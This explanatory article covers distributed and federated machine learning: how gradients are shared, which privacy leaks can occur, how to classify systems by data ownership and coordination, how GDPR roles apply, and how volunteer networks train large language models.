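# Distributed learning over centralised and decentralised data: who owns the data, who trains the model, and who can see what

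## How training is shared between machines, and what can leak

Distributed learning means training one machine-learning model on several machines at once. A company with a large dataset may split it across many machines so that training finishes sooner. Several hospitals that are not allowed to hand over their patient records may each train on their own records and combine only the results. The arithmetic is nearly the same in both cases, but what each party can see is very different and depends on who owns the data, who does the computing and who combines the results.

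### Parameters, gradients and batches

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Yang (2022), in *Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, writes it as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. Training searches for values of θ that make the average loss over the training records small. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, but one is enough to show the method.

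Suppose the model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of euros, as θ times the number of rooms, x. The loss is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)², where y is the true rent. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to θ, which is x(θx − y). If the gradient is negative, increasing θ lowers the loss; if it is positive, decreasing θ does. With more parameters, the gradient is a list with one slope per parameter.

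Trainers rarely go through the whole dataset before each adjustment. They take a small random selection of records, a mini-batch, average the gradients over it, and make one step:

new θ = old θ − η × (average gradient)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Then they draw another mini-batch and repeat. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Yang notes that small batches make each step quick but progress towards a good θ unsteady.

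Now put four records on two machines, two on each, and start from θ = 1.

| Machine | Rooms (x) | Rent (y) | Prediction (θx) | Error (θx − y) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 4 | −5 | −20 |

Machine A averages its two gradients and gets −3, and machine B does the same and gets −13. Whoever combines the results needs only these two averages, not the records. The mean of the two averages is −8, which is what a single machine holding all four records would get, since (−2 − 4 − 6 − 20) / 4 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves from 1 to 1.8 and the average loss drops from 4.625 to 0.625.

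The equality depends on the batches being the same size. If A held the first three records and B only the last, their averages would be −4 and −20, and the plain average of those, −12, would be wrong. Weighting each machine's average by its number of records gives the correct −8. Federated averaging, the standard algorithm for training across many data owners, uses this weighting (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026, *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*).

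It also holds for only one step. If A and B each take two steps on their own records before averaging, A reaches 1.525 and B reaches 1.975, which average to 1.75. Two steps on the pooled records would have reached 2.0. Many systems use longer local training despite this discrepancy because it greatly reduces communication, as Martínez-Luaña, Fernández-Veiga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing applied to general distributed learning*.

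Each machine sends back an update, which can be either its gradient or its changed parameters. After a single step, the choice makes no difference to privacy. If machine A returns its local model, θ = 1.3, instead of its gradient, anyone who knows the starting point and the learning rate can recover the gradient by computing (1 − 1.3) / 0.1 = −3.

### Four roles

Distributed learning involves four distinct roles. The data owner holds a dataset and decides what may be done with it. The second role is computing the gradients. The master (also called the server, coordinator or aggregator) hands out the work or the current model and combines the updates into a global model. The fourth role is receiving the finished model. Any machine that takes part in training is a node, and a node that trains on someone else's data is a worker.

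One party can fill several of these roles. A firm that trains on its own records in its own data centre fills all four, so it has little reason to worry about what the nodes can see. With Gboard, Google's mobile keyboard, the roles are divided. Users own what they type, their phones do the computing, Google acts as master, and the finished model goes back to the phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model released this way may be on hundreds of millions of devices, and that anyone who fully compromises one of them can read the model's parameters. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues consider another arrangement, in which a data owner who is short of computing power or time acts as master and delegates the training to outside workers.

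Ideally each party would learn only what its role requires. In Avent and colleagues' strict version of this ideal, an analyst who only decides whether a model passes a quality threshold would learn yes or no, without seeing the data or the parameters. Real systems reveal much more. Avent and colleagues protect each part of a system separately, then compare the whole system with the ideal.

### Two reasons to distribute

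An owner who can pool the data distributes training to make it faster or to get more memory. Bourgerie and colleagues call this parallel computing. It includes dividing the dataset among machines and dividing the model, which helps when the model is too large for one machine.

The other reason is that nobody can pool the data. Privacy law may forbid it, the owners may refuse, or, with robots and sensors, the network may be too weak to carry it all. Each owner often has too few records to train a good model alone, so cooperating can help. But the conditions for training are worse than in a data centre, where, according to Avent and colleagues, an operator typically has between one and a thousand machines and can shuffle the records and distribute them evenly. Training across phones may draw on a population of up to ten billion devices. Each holds whatever data its user produced, and 5 per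 cent or more of the devices in a given round are expected to drop out.

Research on data that cannot be pooled began long before deep learning. Avent and colleagues trace cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data to the early 1980s, and two papers brought the problem to data mining in 2000. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, Agrawal and Srikant (2000) sought to build accurate models without access to precise individual records, and trained a decision tree on deliberately perturbed values. In *Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, Lindell and Pinkas considered two parties who wanted to mine their combined confidential databases without revealing anything unnecessary. In the early 2010s, researchers distributed training within data centres to gain speed and memory. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, built a framework called DistBelief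 to train networks with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of processor cores. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016 for training by "a loose federation of participating devices" under a central server. They had phones in mind, but Avent and colleagues later widened the definition to cover small groups of organisations such as hospitals and banks.

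### What can leak

Sending updates instead of records helps protect privacy. An update contains no more information about a user than the raw data does, and usually far less, and the master needs to keep it only briefly. But Avent and colleagues state explicitly that this gives no formal guarantee of privacy, and they note that an observer with the previous model and one user's gradient can sometimes infer a training example.

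The simplest leak requires no attack, because any worker to whom an owner sends raw data can read it.

Reconstruction from updates, or gradient inversion, recovers training records from what a node sends back, typically by searching for records that would have produced the same gradient. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post by a British government unit, shows nearly perfect copies of pictures recovered in attacks on four image models. Averaging makes recovery harder because it mixes records together, as in the rent example, where −3 blends two flats. A node with only one record would send that record's gradient unmixed. Bourgerie and colleagues report that the attacks work much less well when an attacker sees only an aggregate over many nodes and large batches.

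Membership inference aims only to find out whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can do harm. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where being in the dataset reveals the diagnosis. One widely used attack works because training lowers the model's loss on the records it uses. The attacker computes the loss on a candidate record and guesses "member" if that loss is below the average training loss.

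The rent model after its first step shows how rough this guess can be. With a threshold of 0.625, the attacker correctly calls the two-room flat at 400 euros a member, because its loss is 0.08, but wrongly rules out the four-room flat at 900, whose loss is 1.62. A two-room flat at 360 that was never in the data has a loss of zero, so the attacker wrongly counts it as a member. A model with one parameter is too small to memorise individual records, but deep networks are large enough to do so. In Yang's tests on twelve image classifiers, the degree of overfitting, meaning how closely a model had fitted its own training records, significantly affected how well such attacks worked.

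What an attacker learns also depends on which model they test. A successful attack on the global model shows that somebody's dataset contained the record, but Martínez-Luaña and colleagues note that a successful attack on the local model returned by one node also shows whose dataset it was.

Property inference concerns the training dataset as a whole, such as the fraction of records with some sensitive attribute. It need not expose any individual, but a hospital or bank might still object to a competitor learning the make-up of its patients or customers.

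Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, targets the parameters. The usual victim is a company that sells a model's predictions and keeps the model secret. The attacker has what Yang calls black-box access, the ability to send queries and see answers, and uses the answers to build a substitute that performs about as well. NIST reports that exact extraction is impossible in this setting. In distributed training, an attacker may not need to build a substitute. A node that receives the global model in the clear to train it has white-box access, meaning it can see the parameters and the structure, from the first round, even if the model was supposed to stay with the master. White-box access also allows stronger versions of the other attacks.

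### During training and afterwards

These leaks occur at different times and need different defences. CDEI distinguishes "input privacy", which protects what goes into the computation during training, chiefly the updates, from "output privacy", which limits what the finished model reveals about its training data. Avent and colleagues draw a similar distinction between how the parties compute a result and what the result contains.

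Neither input privacy nor output privacy guarantees the other. A firm that trains a model on its own data in its own building has almost no input-privacy problem, but it faces the full output-privacy problem if it releases the model. CDEI's examples of output-privacy failures include pictures extracted from an image generator and text extracted from the language model GPT-2. These attacks work on the finished model alone, so perfect secrecy during training would not have stopped them. CDEI, since renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, therefore concludes in *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) that a complete system has to combine input and output privacy. The strongest known method for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much one person's data can change the result.

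The example of the two flat owners also illustrates this gap. Suppose A and B use a protocol that reveals only the average of their gradients, so both see −8. The owner of A knows that A contributed −3 and can calculate B's exact gradient as 2 × (−8) − (−3) = −13, even though the protocol worked as designed.

That example also shows that input and output are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Each round outputs a global model that becomes the starting point for the next, and the nodes usually see every version. Bourgerie and colleagues count this as a separate leak. An observer who watches the global model change may be able to tell when records with a certain property first entered the training data.

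### Who is looking

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees, which depends on its role. According to Avent and colleagues, an honest-but-curious master can inspect every message it receives in every round, including individual updates if nothing hides them. An honest-but-curious node that holds its own data sees what the master sends it, but only in the rounds it takes part in. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues point out that such parties are practically impossible to detect because they do nothing observably wrong.

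A malicious party may also break the rules, for example by sending false updates. Bourgerie and colleagues cite attacks in which a node shapes its contributions to extract information about other nodes' data. Some malicious parties only want to spoil the model or plant a hidden flaw in it, which is more a security problem than a privacy one.

Colluding parties can pool what they see while still following the protocol. If the rent example has a third owner, C, then A can no longer isolate B's gradient by subtraction, because A can work out only the sum of B's and C's. But if A and C share what they know, they can recover B's gradient. Designers therefore usually state a limit on collusion. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues assume that at most c of the N nodes collude, and bound the leakage for that number. Avent and colleagues describe guarantees that hold while an adversary watches the server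 and controls up to some fraction of the clients, and that weaken if it controls more. They add that a system may protect its users well against the analysts who receive the model but not at all against a malicious server, so a claim that a system is private means little unless it specifies which party the users are protected against.

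## How to classify a system by its data owner and its master

Martínez-Luaña and colleagues sort distributed training into two categories by who owns the data. In distributed learning over centralised data (DLCD), one party owns the whole dataset and acts as master. It splits the dataset into one part per node and sends each node its part with the current model. In distributed learning over decentralised data (DLDD), the nodes already own the data, so the master sends only the model. After that, the two procedures are the same, with the nodes returning local models for the master to combine in each round. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues acknowledge that DLDD is federated learning, renamed so that the two labels would match.

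The network traffic is also nearly the same in both settings. Suppose five nodes train a 1-gigabyte model on 10 gigabytes of data. If the data is centralised, its owner first sends the nodes 10 gigabytes of records. After that, each round moves 10 gigabytes in either setting, because five copies of the model go out and five come back. Someone who saw only the fiftieth round would need to know something about the parties to tell whether the nodes were training on their own records or someone else's.

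The taxonomy leaves some cases out. Both categories have a master, so neither covers nodes that average their models among themselves. In the one-owner category the master is also the owner, which does not fit a company that hires someone else to run the training. The word "owner" is also ambiguous. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues introduce one of their three ways to secure training as meant for when "there is only one owner (master)", but in their detailed description every node trains on its own private dataset and the master owns the model. They then classify this method under decentralised data, which seems right.

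Four questions, taken in order, cope better with such cases:

1. Who held the records before training began?
2. Can the organiser give any record to any node, and reshuffle the records later?
3. Who computes on each record, its owner or a worker?
4. Does a master combine the results, and does it see each node's result separately?

### Whether the records can move

The question about reshuffling comes from a table in which Avent and colleagues compare training in a data centre with two kinds of federated learning. "Cross-silo" means that the nodes are organisations, and "cross-device" that they are phones or similar devices. These are the rows that matter most for classification:

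| | Data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the records | Any node can read any part | Each node can read only its own | Each node can read only its own |
| How the records are divided | However the organiser likes, and it can change the division | Fixed, by record or by feature | Fixed, by record |
| Typical number of nodes | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
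| How often a node takes part | Possibly every round | Possibly every round | Probably once per task |
| What the coordinator sees | Has access to the stored data | Never sees raw data | Never sees raw data |

Reshuffling records between machines can affect the result of training. In the rent example, machine A had the two smallest flats, and two local steps on each machine led to an average of 1.75, short of the 2.0 from pooled records. An owner of all four records could instead give A the one-room and four-room flats and B the other two. A would then reach 2.265 and B 1.675, which average to 1.97. Two separate landlords could not make that swap without showing each other their records.

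The table also shows that nodes differ in how many versions of the global model they receive. A hospital that takes part in every round gets every version, while a phone that takes part once gets only one during training.

Asking who held the records usually leads to the same classification as asking whether they can move, but not always. Avent and colleagues count "geo-distributed datacenters" among the possible nodes of cross-silo federated learning. If one company runs all of those data centres, it is the only owner, but its records may still have to stay where they are because the links are too slow or a law forbids the transfer. The company then has the engineering problems of federated learning, such as local datasets that differ from one another. It does not have the same privacy problem, because an update sent from its Irish data centre to its American one stays inside the company.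 So it makes sense to put the company in the centralised-data setting by ownership and to note separately that its records cannot be moved.

### Who computes, and who combines

In ordinary federated learning, each data owner computes on its own records. An owner can also hire a worker to do the computing and still own the data, so who owns the data and who computes on it have to be separate questions. For example, if five clinics each rent a server from the same cloud company, there are five data owners, but one company operates all the machines that read the records.

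Classifying a system by its master requires knowing whether one exists, whether it sees single updates or only their sum, and who it is. A master learns much less from a sum of updates than from single ones. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues describe the master as a role that one of the nodes adopts. If that node is a hospital with its own patients, it can read its competitors' updates, but they cannot read its own.

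Large systems may have masters at several levels. Bourgerie and colleagues describe hierarchical aggregation, in which local servers, such as those at a mobile network's base stations, each combine the updates of nearby nodes and send the result to a central server. The central server may see only these combined results, while each local server sees individual nodes' updates. Someone classifying the system therefore has to consider each level separately.

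### Ownership and coordination vary independently

The number of data owners does not determine whether a system has a master. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives examples for most cells of the grid below.

| | One data owner | Many data owners |
|---|---|---|
| **With a master** | A company's training job on Spark | Gboard |
| **Without a master** | A company's training job using Nvidia's NCCL library | Organisations that run D-PSGD on their own records |

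Spark is a framework for processing large datasets on a cluster. When it trains a model, a master node waits for all the workers to finish a batch and then combines their parameters. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between its graphics processors, offers ring all-reduce, which Baidu had earlier brought into deep learning. The machines form a ring and pass partial sums to their neighbours until every machine has the total, so no machine needs to collect all the updates.

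The last cell names an algorithm, D-PSGD (decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent), while the others name products. Each node averages its model with those of its neighbours and adjusts the result with a gradient from its own data. Guo and colleagues call it the most widely used algorithm for training without a master. They present it as a solution to congestion at the master, a problem that a single owner also has. The algorithm doesn't depend on who owns the data, so a company could run D-PSGD in its own data centre, and that system would belong in the adjacent cell.

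### What "decentralised" refers to

Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "decentralised", which can describe either the data or the coordination. Gboard has decentralised data and centralised coordination, while a company using ring all-reduce has centralised data and decentralised coordination. Writers disagree about whether to call each of these systems decentralised or centralised.

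Guo and colleagues use "centralised" and "decentralised" to describe the route that parameters take between machines. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues use the words to describe the data in their category names, but they also call the whole field "decentralized learning", including the case with a single data owner. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) uses both senses in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*. It describes the data in federated learning generally as decentralised, and it uses "Decentralised Federated Learning" for the kind that has no server.

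That last term contradicts Avent and colleagues' definition of federated learning, which requires a central server and expressly excludes peer-to-peer training. It also requires raw data to stay where it is, though a redefinition proposed in 2024 puts privacy principles ahead of the data's location.

Bourgerie and colleagues avoid most of the confusion by using separate terms for who holds the data and how the models are combined. Their umbrella term, "distributed learning", includes parallel computing and "collaborative learning", where the data stays private to its owners. They then describe how the nodes combine their models as centralised, decentralised or hierarchical aggregation. Outside their survey, though, "collaborative learning" is as ambiguous as the other terms. Guo and colleagues define it in almost the same way, as training in which participants keep their datasets, but illustrate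 it with systems in which a scheduler tells workers which part of the data to load.

| Arrangement | Bourgerie and colleagues | Avent and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, master | Parallel computing | Datacentre distributed learning | Centralised | Centralised |
| One owner, no master | Parallel computing | No separate name | Decentralised | Centralised |
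| Many owners, master | Federated learning | Federated learning | Centralised | Federated learning with a central server |
| Many owners, no master | Decentralised learning | Fully decentralised or peer-to-peer learning | Decentralised | Decentralised federated learning |

Before relying on the label "decentralised", a reader should check whether the records stayed with several owners and whether anyone collected the updates.

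### Splitting by record or by feature

Data can be split among many owners in two ways. In a split by record (horizontal), every owner has the same kind of information about different people or things. In a split by feature (vertical), the owners have different information about the same people or things. Bourgerie and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that examine the same patients, one with lung X-rays and the other with respiratory tests.

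A split by feature changes what the nodes have to exchange. Suppose owner A knows the number of rooms in each of the four flats and owner B knows the rents. Neither can compute the gradient x(θx − y) alone. A could send B the predictions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B could send back the errors −2, −2, −2 and −5, which A needs for the gradient. But A could then subtract each error from its prediction to get the exact rent, and B, which knows that θ is 1, could tell that the predictions are the room numbers. Larger models exchange intermediate results that are harder to interpret, but the owners still exchange something about each record, and Bourgerie and colleagues rate the privacy exposure as severe compared with a split by record. The owners must also start by working out which records they have in common, which can reveal who their customers or patients are.

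### What it means to own data

The party that holds a dataset usually also decides how it is used. But a hosting company holds records that it is not allowed to use for its own purposes, and a head office may decide how to use records that have never been on its own machines.

The GDPR, the European data protection law, assigns responsibility according to who makes the decisions. A controller determines the purposes and means of using personal data, or the "why" and the "how" in *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from the French regulator CNIL. A processor uses the data on a controller's behalf. Neither is quite the same as an owner, and a controller need not hold any data. The EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities, states this explicitly in draft guidelines on scientific research issued for consultation in April 2026.

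In one of its examples, a retail analytics company runs a loyalty card scheme and holds the purchase records. A university that wants to study how people shop decides on the purpose, the method and the data it needs, and hires the company to process the records. The university is the controller, although it neither holds nor processes the records. If a customer asks what the study does with their data, the university cannot identify that customer and has to get the answer from the company.

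The same reasoning seems to apply to a firm that designs federated training for other people's devices. If the firm chose the purpose and decided which data the devices would use, it probably has some control, even if it never sees a record. The EDPS says that federated learning keeps personal data "under the control of the controller". That description fits a hospital training on its own patients' records better than it fits a phone, where the user holds the text but the company that wrote the keyboard decided to train a model on it.

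For a rented cluster, the boundary between controller and processor matters most. The EDPB lets a processor decide some practical matters, such as which software to use. If the processor starts using the records for a purpose of its own, it infringes the GDPR and becomes a controller for that use. A cloud company that trained its own model on a customer's records would be an obvious case. The EDPB and CNIL differ slightly on less obvious cases. CNIL counts the hardware, the software and their security among the essential means, which are for the controller to decide. A cloud company that picks the training software and sets the security measures can therefore still be a processor according to the EDPB, but its position is less clear under CNIL's list.

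Several parties can also be joint controllers. In another example from the EDPB, university hospitals, a drug company and a private research institute study a treatment for lymphoma. The patients' records stay in separate databases, and the partners query them through a shared interface without moving them. All the partners are joint controllers for the study because they wrote the research protocol together and run the interface through a committee in which they have equal votes. But who controls a record depends on what it is used for. Each hospital alone is the controller when it uses the same records to treat its patients, and the drug company alone is responsible for a later project to develop a product.

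According to the EDPB, a party that joins a project by merely accepting and following a finished protocol is not always a joint controller under the GDPR, and may look more like a processor. This could matter to a small clinic that joins a federated project on terms already set by a technology company. By contrast, Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, write that clients and servers "naturally share legal responsibility" in federated learning. They are analysing the EU's AI Act, not the GDPR, so both positions can be right. Applying their claim to the GDPR would still require checking who decided what.

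Classifying a system requires looking at both possession and authority. Possession and network access determine who can read a record, while authority determines whether reading it is a leak or part of the job. For example, a customer may pay a cloud company to train a model on its records, which the company's machine must read, but still want to prevent the company's staff from looking at them.

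### The exposure table

Once the roles are clear, an exposure table records what each party can see:

| Party | Raw data | Individual updates | Global model during training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each data owner | | | | |
| Each worker | | | | |
| Operator of the workers' machines | | | | |
| Master | | | | |
| Recipient of the model | | | | |

A plain yes or no is often too coarse to describe what a party can see. An owner may see its own raw data but nobody else's, and a master may see the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. If one party has two roles, its rows have to be read together, since a hospital that is both a data owner and the master knows everything that either role can see. The table has a separate column for the final model because some parties receive only that, and others may help train it but never receive it.

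With no protection added, the rows for the nodes and the master follow from the comparison in Martínez-Luaña and colleagues. In both settings, the master sees the individual updates and the nodes see the global model. The nodes receive raw data from the master if the data is centralised, but raw data never leaves its owner if it is decentralised. The same "yes" can mean different things, because the master learns nothing new from individual updates if it owns all the records, whereas those updates are the main concern if the records belong to the nodes.

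Six cases show how the questions work in practice.

| Case | Who decides about the records | Can records move between nodes? | Who computes | Who combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains on a rented GPU cluster | The company | Yes | The provider's machines | A master, or the machines among themselves |
| A phone keyboard learns from typing | The user and the keyboard's maker, in different respects | No | Each phone | The maker |
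| Five hospitals train a diagnostic model | Each hospital, or all five jointly | No | Each hospital | One of the hospitals, or an outside firm |
| Volunteers train a model on public text | Whoever selects the text | Yes | The volunteers' machines | The organiser, or the volunteers among themselves |
| A company trains across data centres in several countries | The company | Not if law or slow links prevent it | The company | The company |
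| Cars average their models with those of nearby cars | The driver and the manufacturer, in different respects | No | Each car | No single party |

The rented GPU cluster belongs in the centralised-data setting. Whether the job has a master hardly affects privacy, since every machine works for the same customer. The operator's row matters more because, unless something hides the data, the provider could read the records, the updates and every version of the model, even though it only rents out the machines.

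The keyboard's maker never receives the text, so its row has a "no" under raw data. The row has a "yes" under individual updates, unless a protocol hides those updates from the maker.

The five hospitals have many owners and a master, but the description doesn't say who the master is, and their exposure table depends on that. If an outside firm is the master, it sees five separate updates and no hospital sees another's. If one of the hospitals is the master, it sees the other four hospitals' updates. If the hospitals first copy their records into one research database, a model trained on that database belongs in the centralised-data setting, even though the records came from several hospitals. EDPB discusses a similar database, which a university runs with data from several hospitals, and treats the university as the controller for running it. The classification therefore depends on who held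 the records just before training, and not only on where they were first collected.

Volunteers who train a model on public text are workers, because none of them contributes private records and anybody can give any page to any volunteer and reshuffle the pages at any time. The arrangement is therefore closer to a data centre with very poor network connections than to federated learning. It is easy to misclassify because the volunteers' machines, like phones, may be in homes all over the world, and the network may have no centre. The main exposure to check in the table is that of the model, since the organiser can hardly keep it secret and sell access to it if every volunteer receives all the parameters.

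Public text can also contain personal data, and the fact that it is public does not determine who is responsible for it. CNIL treats a company that trains a chatbot on publicly available internet data as the controller of that reuse, because the company decides what the chatbot is for and selects the data. By the same test, the controller in a volunteer project is whoever chose the text and the aim. If the volunteers chose both by vote, the controller might be hard to identify.

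Each car sends its model directly to its neighbours, which belong to other people, and there is no master, so the "yes" under individual updates moves from the master's row to the data owners' rows. The manufacturer might still be a controller if it designed the exchange and chose its purpose, even if no car reports back to it. If it also collects an averaged model from time to time, for example to test it for faults, it receives the global model and needs its own row.

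## One owner and many workers: distributing a centralised dataset

Suppose a company owns 60,000 labelled pictures and has 50 machines on which to train an image classifier. The company is the only data owner, and it also acts as master. Training goes as follows:

1. The master shuffles the pictures and cuts them into 50 parts, called shards, of 1,200 pictures each.
2. It sends each worker one shard and a copy of the current model.
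3. Each worker trains the model on its shard. With mini-batches of 120 pictures, it takes ten steps to go through the shard once.
4. Each worker returns its local model.
5. The master averages the 50 local models into a new global model. The shards are the same size, so a plain average is correct.
6. The master sends out the new global model, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model stops improving. The workers keep their shards.

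According to Martínez-Luaña and colleagues, a master with N workers sends out N shards once. Each round then takes 2N model-sized messages, N to the workers and N back. With 50 workers, the master sends 50 shards at the start, and each round takes 100 messages, or 10,000 over 100 rounds.

The models usually account for nearly all of the traffic. If the pictures are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, the whole dataset is 47 megabytes and each shard is less than one megabyte. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with 11 million parameters, is about 45 megabytes. A single round therefore moves 4.5 gigabytes, about 95 times the size of the dataset.

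If the workers sent the master a result after every mini-batch, the outcome would match training on one machine with batches of 6,000 pictures. But one pass through the data would take ten rounds and 1,000 model-sized messages instead of 100.

If the master waits for every worker, each round lasts until the slowest one finishes. If each of the 50 workers has a 1 per cent chance of stalling in a given round, about 40 per cent of rounds will have at least one stalled worker. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes schedules that reduce this delay. Some systems add backup workers so that the master can proceed without the last few results. Others use stale synchronous training, which lets fast workers run ahead of slow ones by up to a fixed number of rounds.

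If a worker fails permanently, the owner loses little, because the owner still has the shard and can send it to another machine. In federated learning, when a hospital drops out, its records are no longer available for training.

### Parameter servers and all-reduce

Engineers call a master of this kind a parameter server. Its network connection is the bottleneck, because each round it receives 50 models and sends 50, about 2.2 gigabytes each way, while each worker receives one and sends one. The owner can spread the load over several parameter servers that each handle part of the model, or use ring all-reduce, which needs no master.

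In a ring of three machines, for example, each machine might have an update of three numbers: A has (1, 2, 3), B has (4, 5, 6) and C has (7, 8, 9). A sends its first number to B, which adds its own and gets 5. At the same time, B sends its second number to C, which gets 13, and C sends its third to A, which gets 12. Each machine then passes its new partial sum to the next. C completes the total for the first position (12), A for the second (15) and B for the third (18). After two more passes, every machine has all three totals.

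With N machines, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the update. With 50 machines, each sends 1.96 times the size of the update, or about 88 megabytes, and this amount hardly grows as more machines join. The total traffic is nearly the same as with a parameter server, but all the connections share it equally.

A neighbour in the ring does see a small piece of a single update, as B did when A sent it the number 1.

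So far each worker has held the whole model. Large language models don't fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so data centres split the model as well as the data. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several machines share the arithmetic within a layer. Each worker has access to only part of the model, and a worker with only middle layers receives activations instead of raw records.

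### What the workers see

For the 50 workers with a parameter server and no added protection, the exposure table looks like this:

| Party | Raw data | Individual updates | Global model during training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company (data owner and master) | All 60,000 pictures | All 50 in every round | Every version | Yes |
| Each worker | Its 1,200 pictures | Its own | Every version | All but the last averaging |
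| Operator of the workers' machines | Every shard on its machines | Every update computed there | Every version | All but the last averaging |
| Recipient of the model | No | No | No | Yes |

Even if the workers never receive the last average, this doesn't really protect the model, because one late round changes it very little. With all-reduce, the workers do the averaging themselves and hold the final model too.

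Reshuffling the data lets each worker see more of it. A worker that keeps the same shard sees 2 per cent of the pictures. If the master assigns new random shards for every pass, the worker will have seen about 18 per cent after 10 passes and 87 per cent after 100. An owner worried about how much its workers see might therefore keep the shards fixed, even though reshuffling generally helps training.

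How much this matters depends on who runs the workers. If the machines are in the owner's data centre, the first three rows of the table describe the same party, and the remaining risks are break-ins, hacking and misuse by the owner's staff.

If the owner rents all 50 machines from one cloud provider, that provider can read all 60,000 pictures, so dividing them into shards gives no protection against it. Using two providers would halve what each could read, but the owner would have to trust both. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) proposes training language models on underused GPUs at many institutions, whose machines are behind firewalls and run incompatible software that no single operator controls. An owner with private records would have to assess each institution separately.

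Machines owned by strangers are even harder to assess. A patent covered in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes training AI on the GPUs of idle gaming PCs, possibly rewarding their owners. A gamer with one of 50 shards would see only 1,200 pictures, but someone who registered ten machines under different names would see a fifth of the dataset. Payment also gives people a reason to send back made-up results instead of doing the computation.

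### Volunteers and public text

Organisers who train a language model on public web text have no records to hide, so they can afford to use strangers' machines. Their concerns are whether the results are genuine and who ends up with the model. In recent years several groups have trained models of considerable size this way:

| Model | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Who could contribute |
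|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with the hardware |

Home internet connections are far too slow for the training methods that data centres use. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that one exchange of gradients for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes over a residential connection, whereas a data centre completes a training step in under a second. Volunteers also leave without warning and may not come back, while data centres rarely lose a machine for good. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, but the operator of such a cluster can replace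 a faulty GPU and restart from a saved copy of the model.

Organisers deal with the slow connections by having workers communicate less often and send less each time. Nous Research runs Psyche, the network behind Consilience, and coordinates it through the Solana blockchain. The company's *Democratizing AI* puts the reduction in data transfer at several orders of magnitude.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe this process in detail in *Covenant-72B*. Each participant, or peer, trains for 30 steps on its assigned text and calculates how much each parameter has changed. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at ordinary 32-bit precision, about 146 times less. The peer carries most of what it left out over to its next update.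 Each round has 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs are busy 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is an easy model to match in 2026. The result does show that strangers' machines can train a usable model of this size.

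"Strangers" needs some qualification, though, because Covenant-72B's peers were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peers over the whole run. Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of volunteer computing. Its 330 contributor nodes used mostly consumer GPUs, and over 40 days nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the computing power it used, the run was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional cluster. CrowdGPT, a smaller project, has released *Crowd-v1*, a model for volunteers to train together. Its parameters, about 657 million in total, are all set at random, and published checksums let participants confirm that they have the same file.

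### Catching false results

In the Covenant run, a program called a validator selects which updates to use. It measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies a peer's update, and measures the loss again. A useless update won't lower the loss. To catch peers that copy someone else's update, the validator also compares the improvement on the peer's assigned text with that on other text. An update that helps more on the other text gets a negative score, because an update trained on the assigned text should help most there.

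The validator doesn't have time to test every peer in every round, so it tests some and keeps a running ranking. It also scales the updates so that no peer can dominate the average by sending very large values. In a typical round, a mean of 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had them included. The difference overstates the amount of cheating, because some updates were left out for poor quality and the organisers accepted at most 20 per round.

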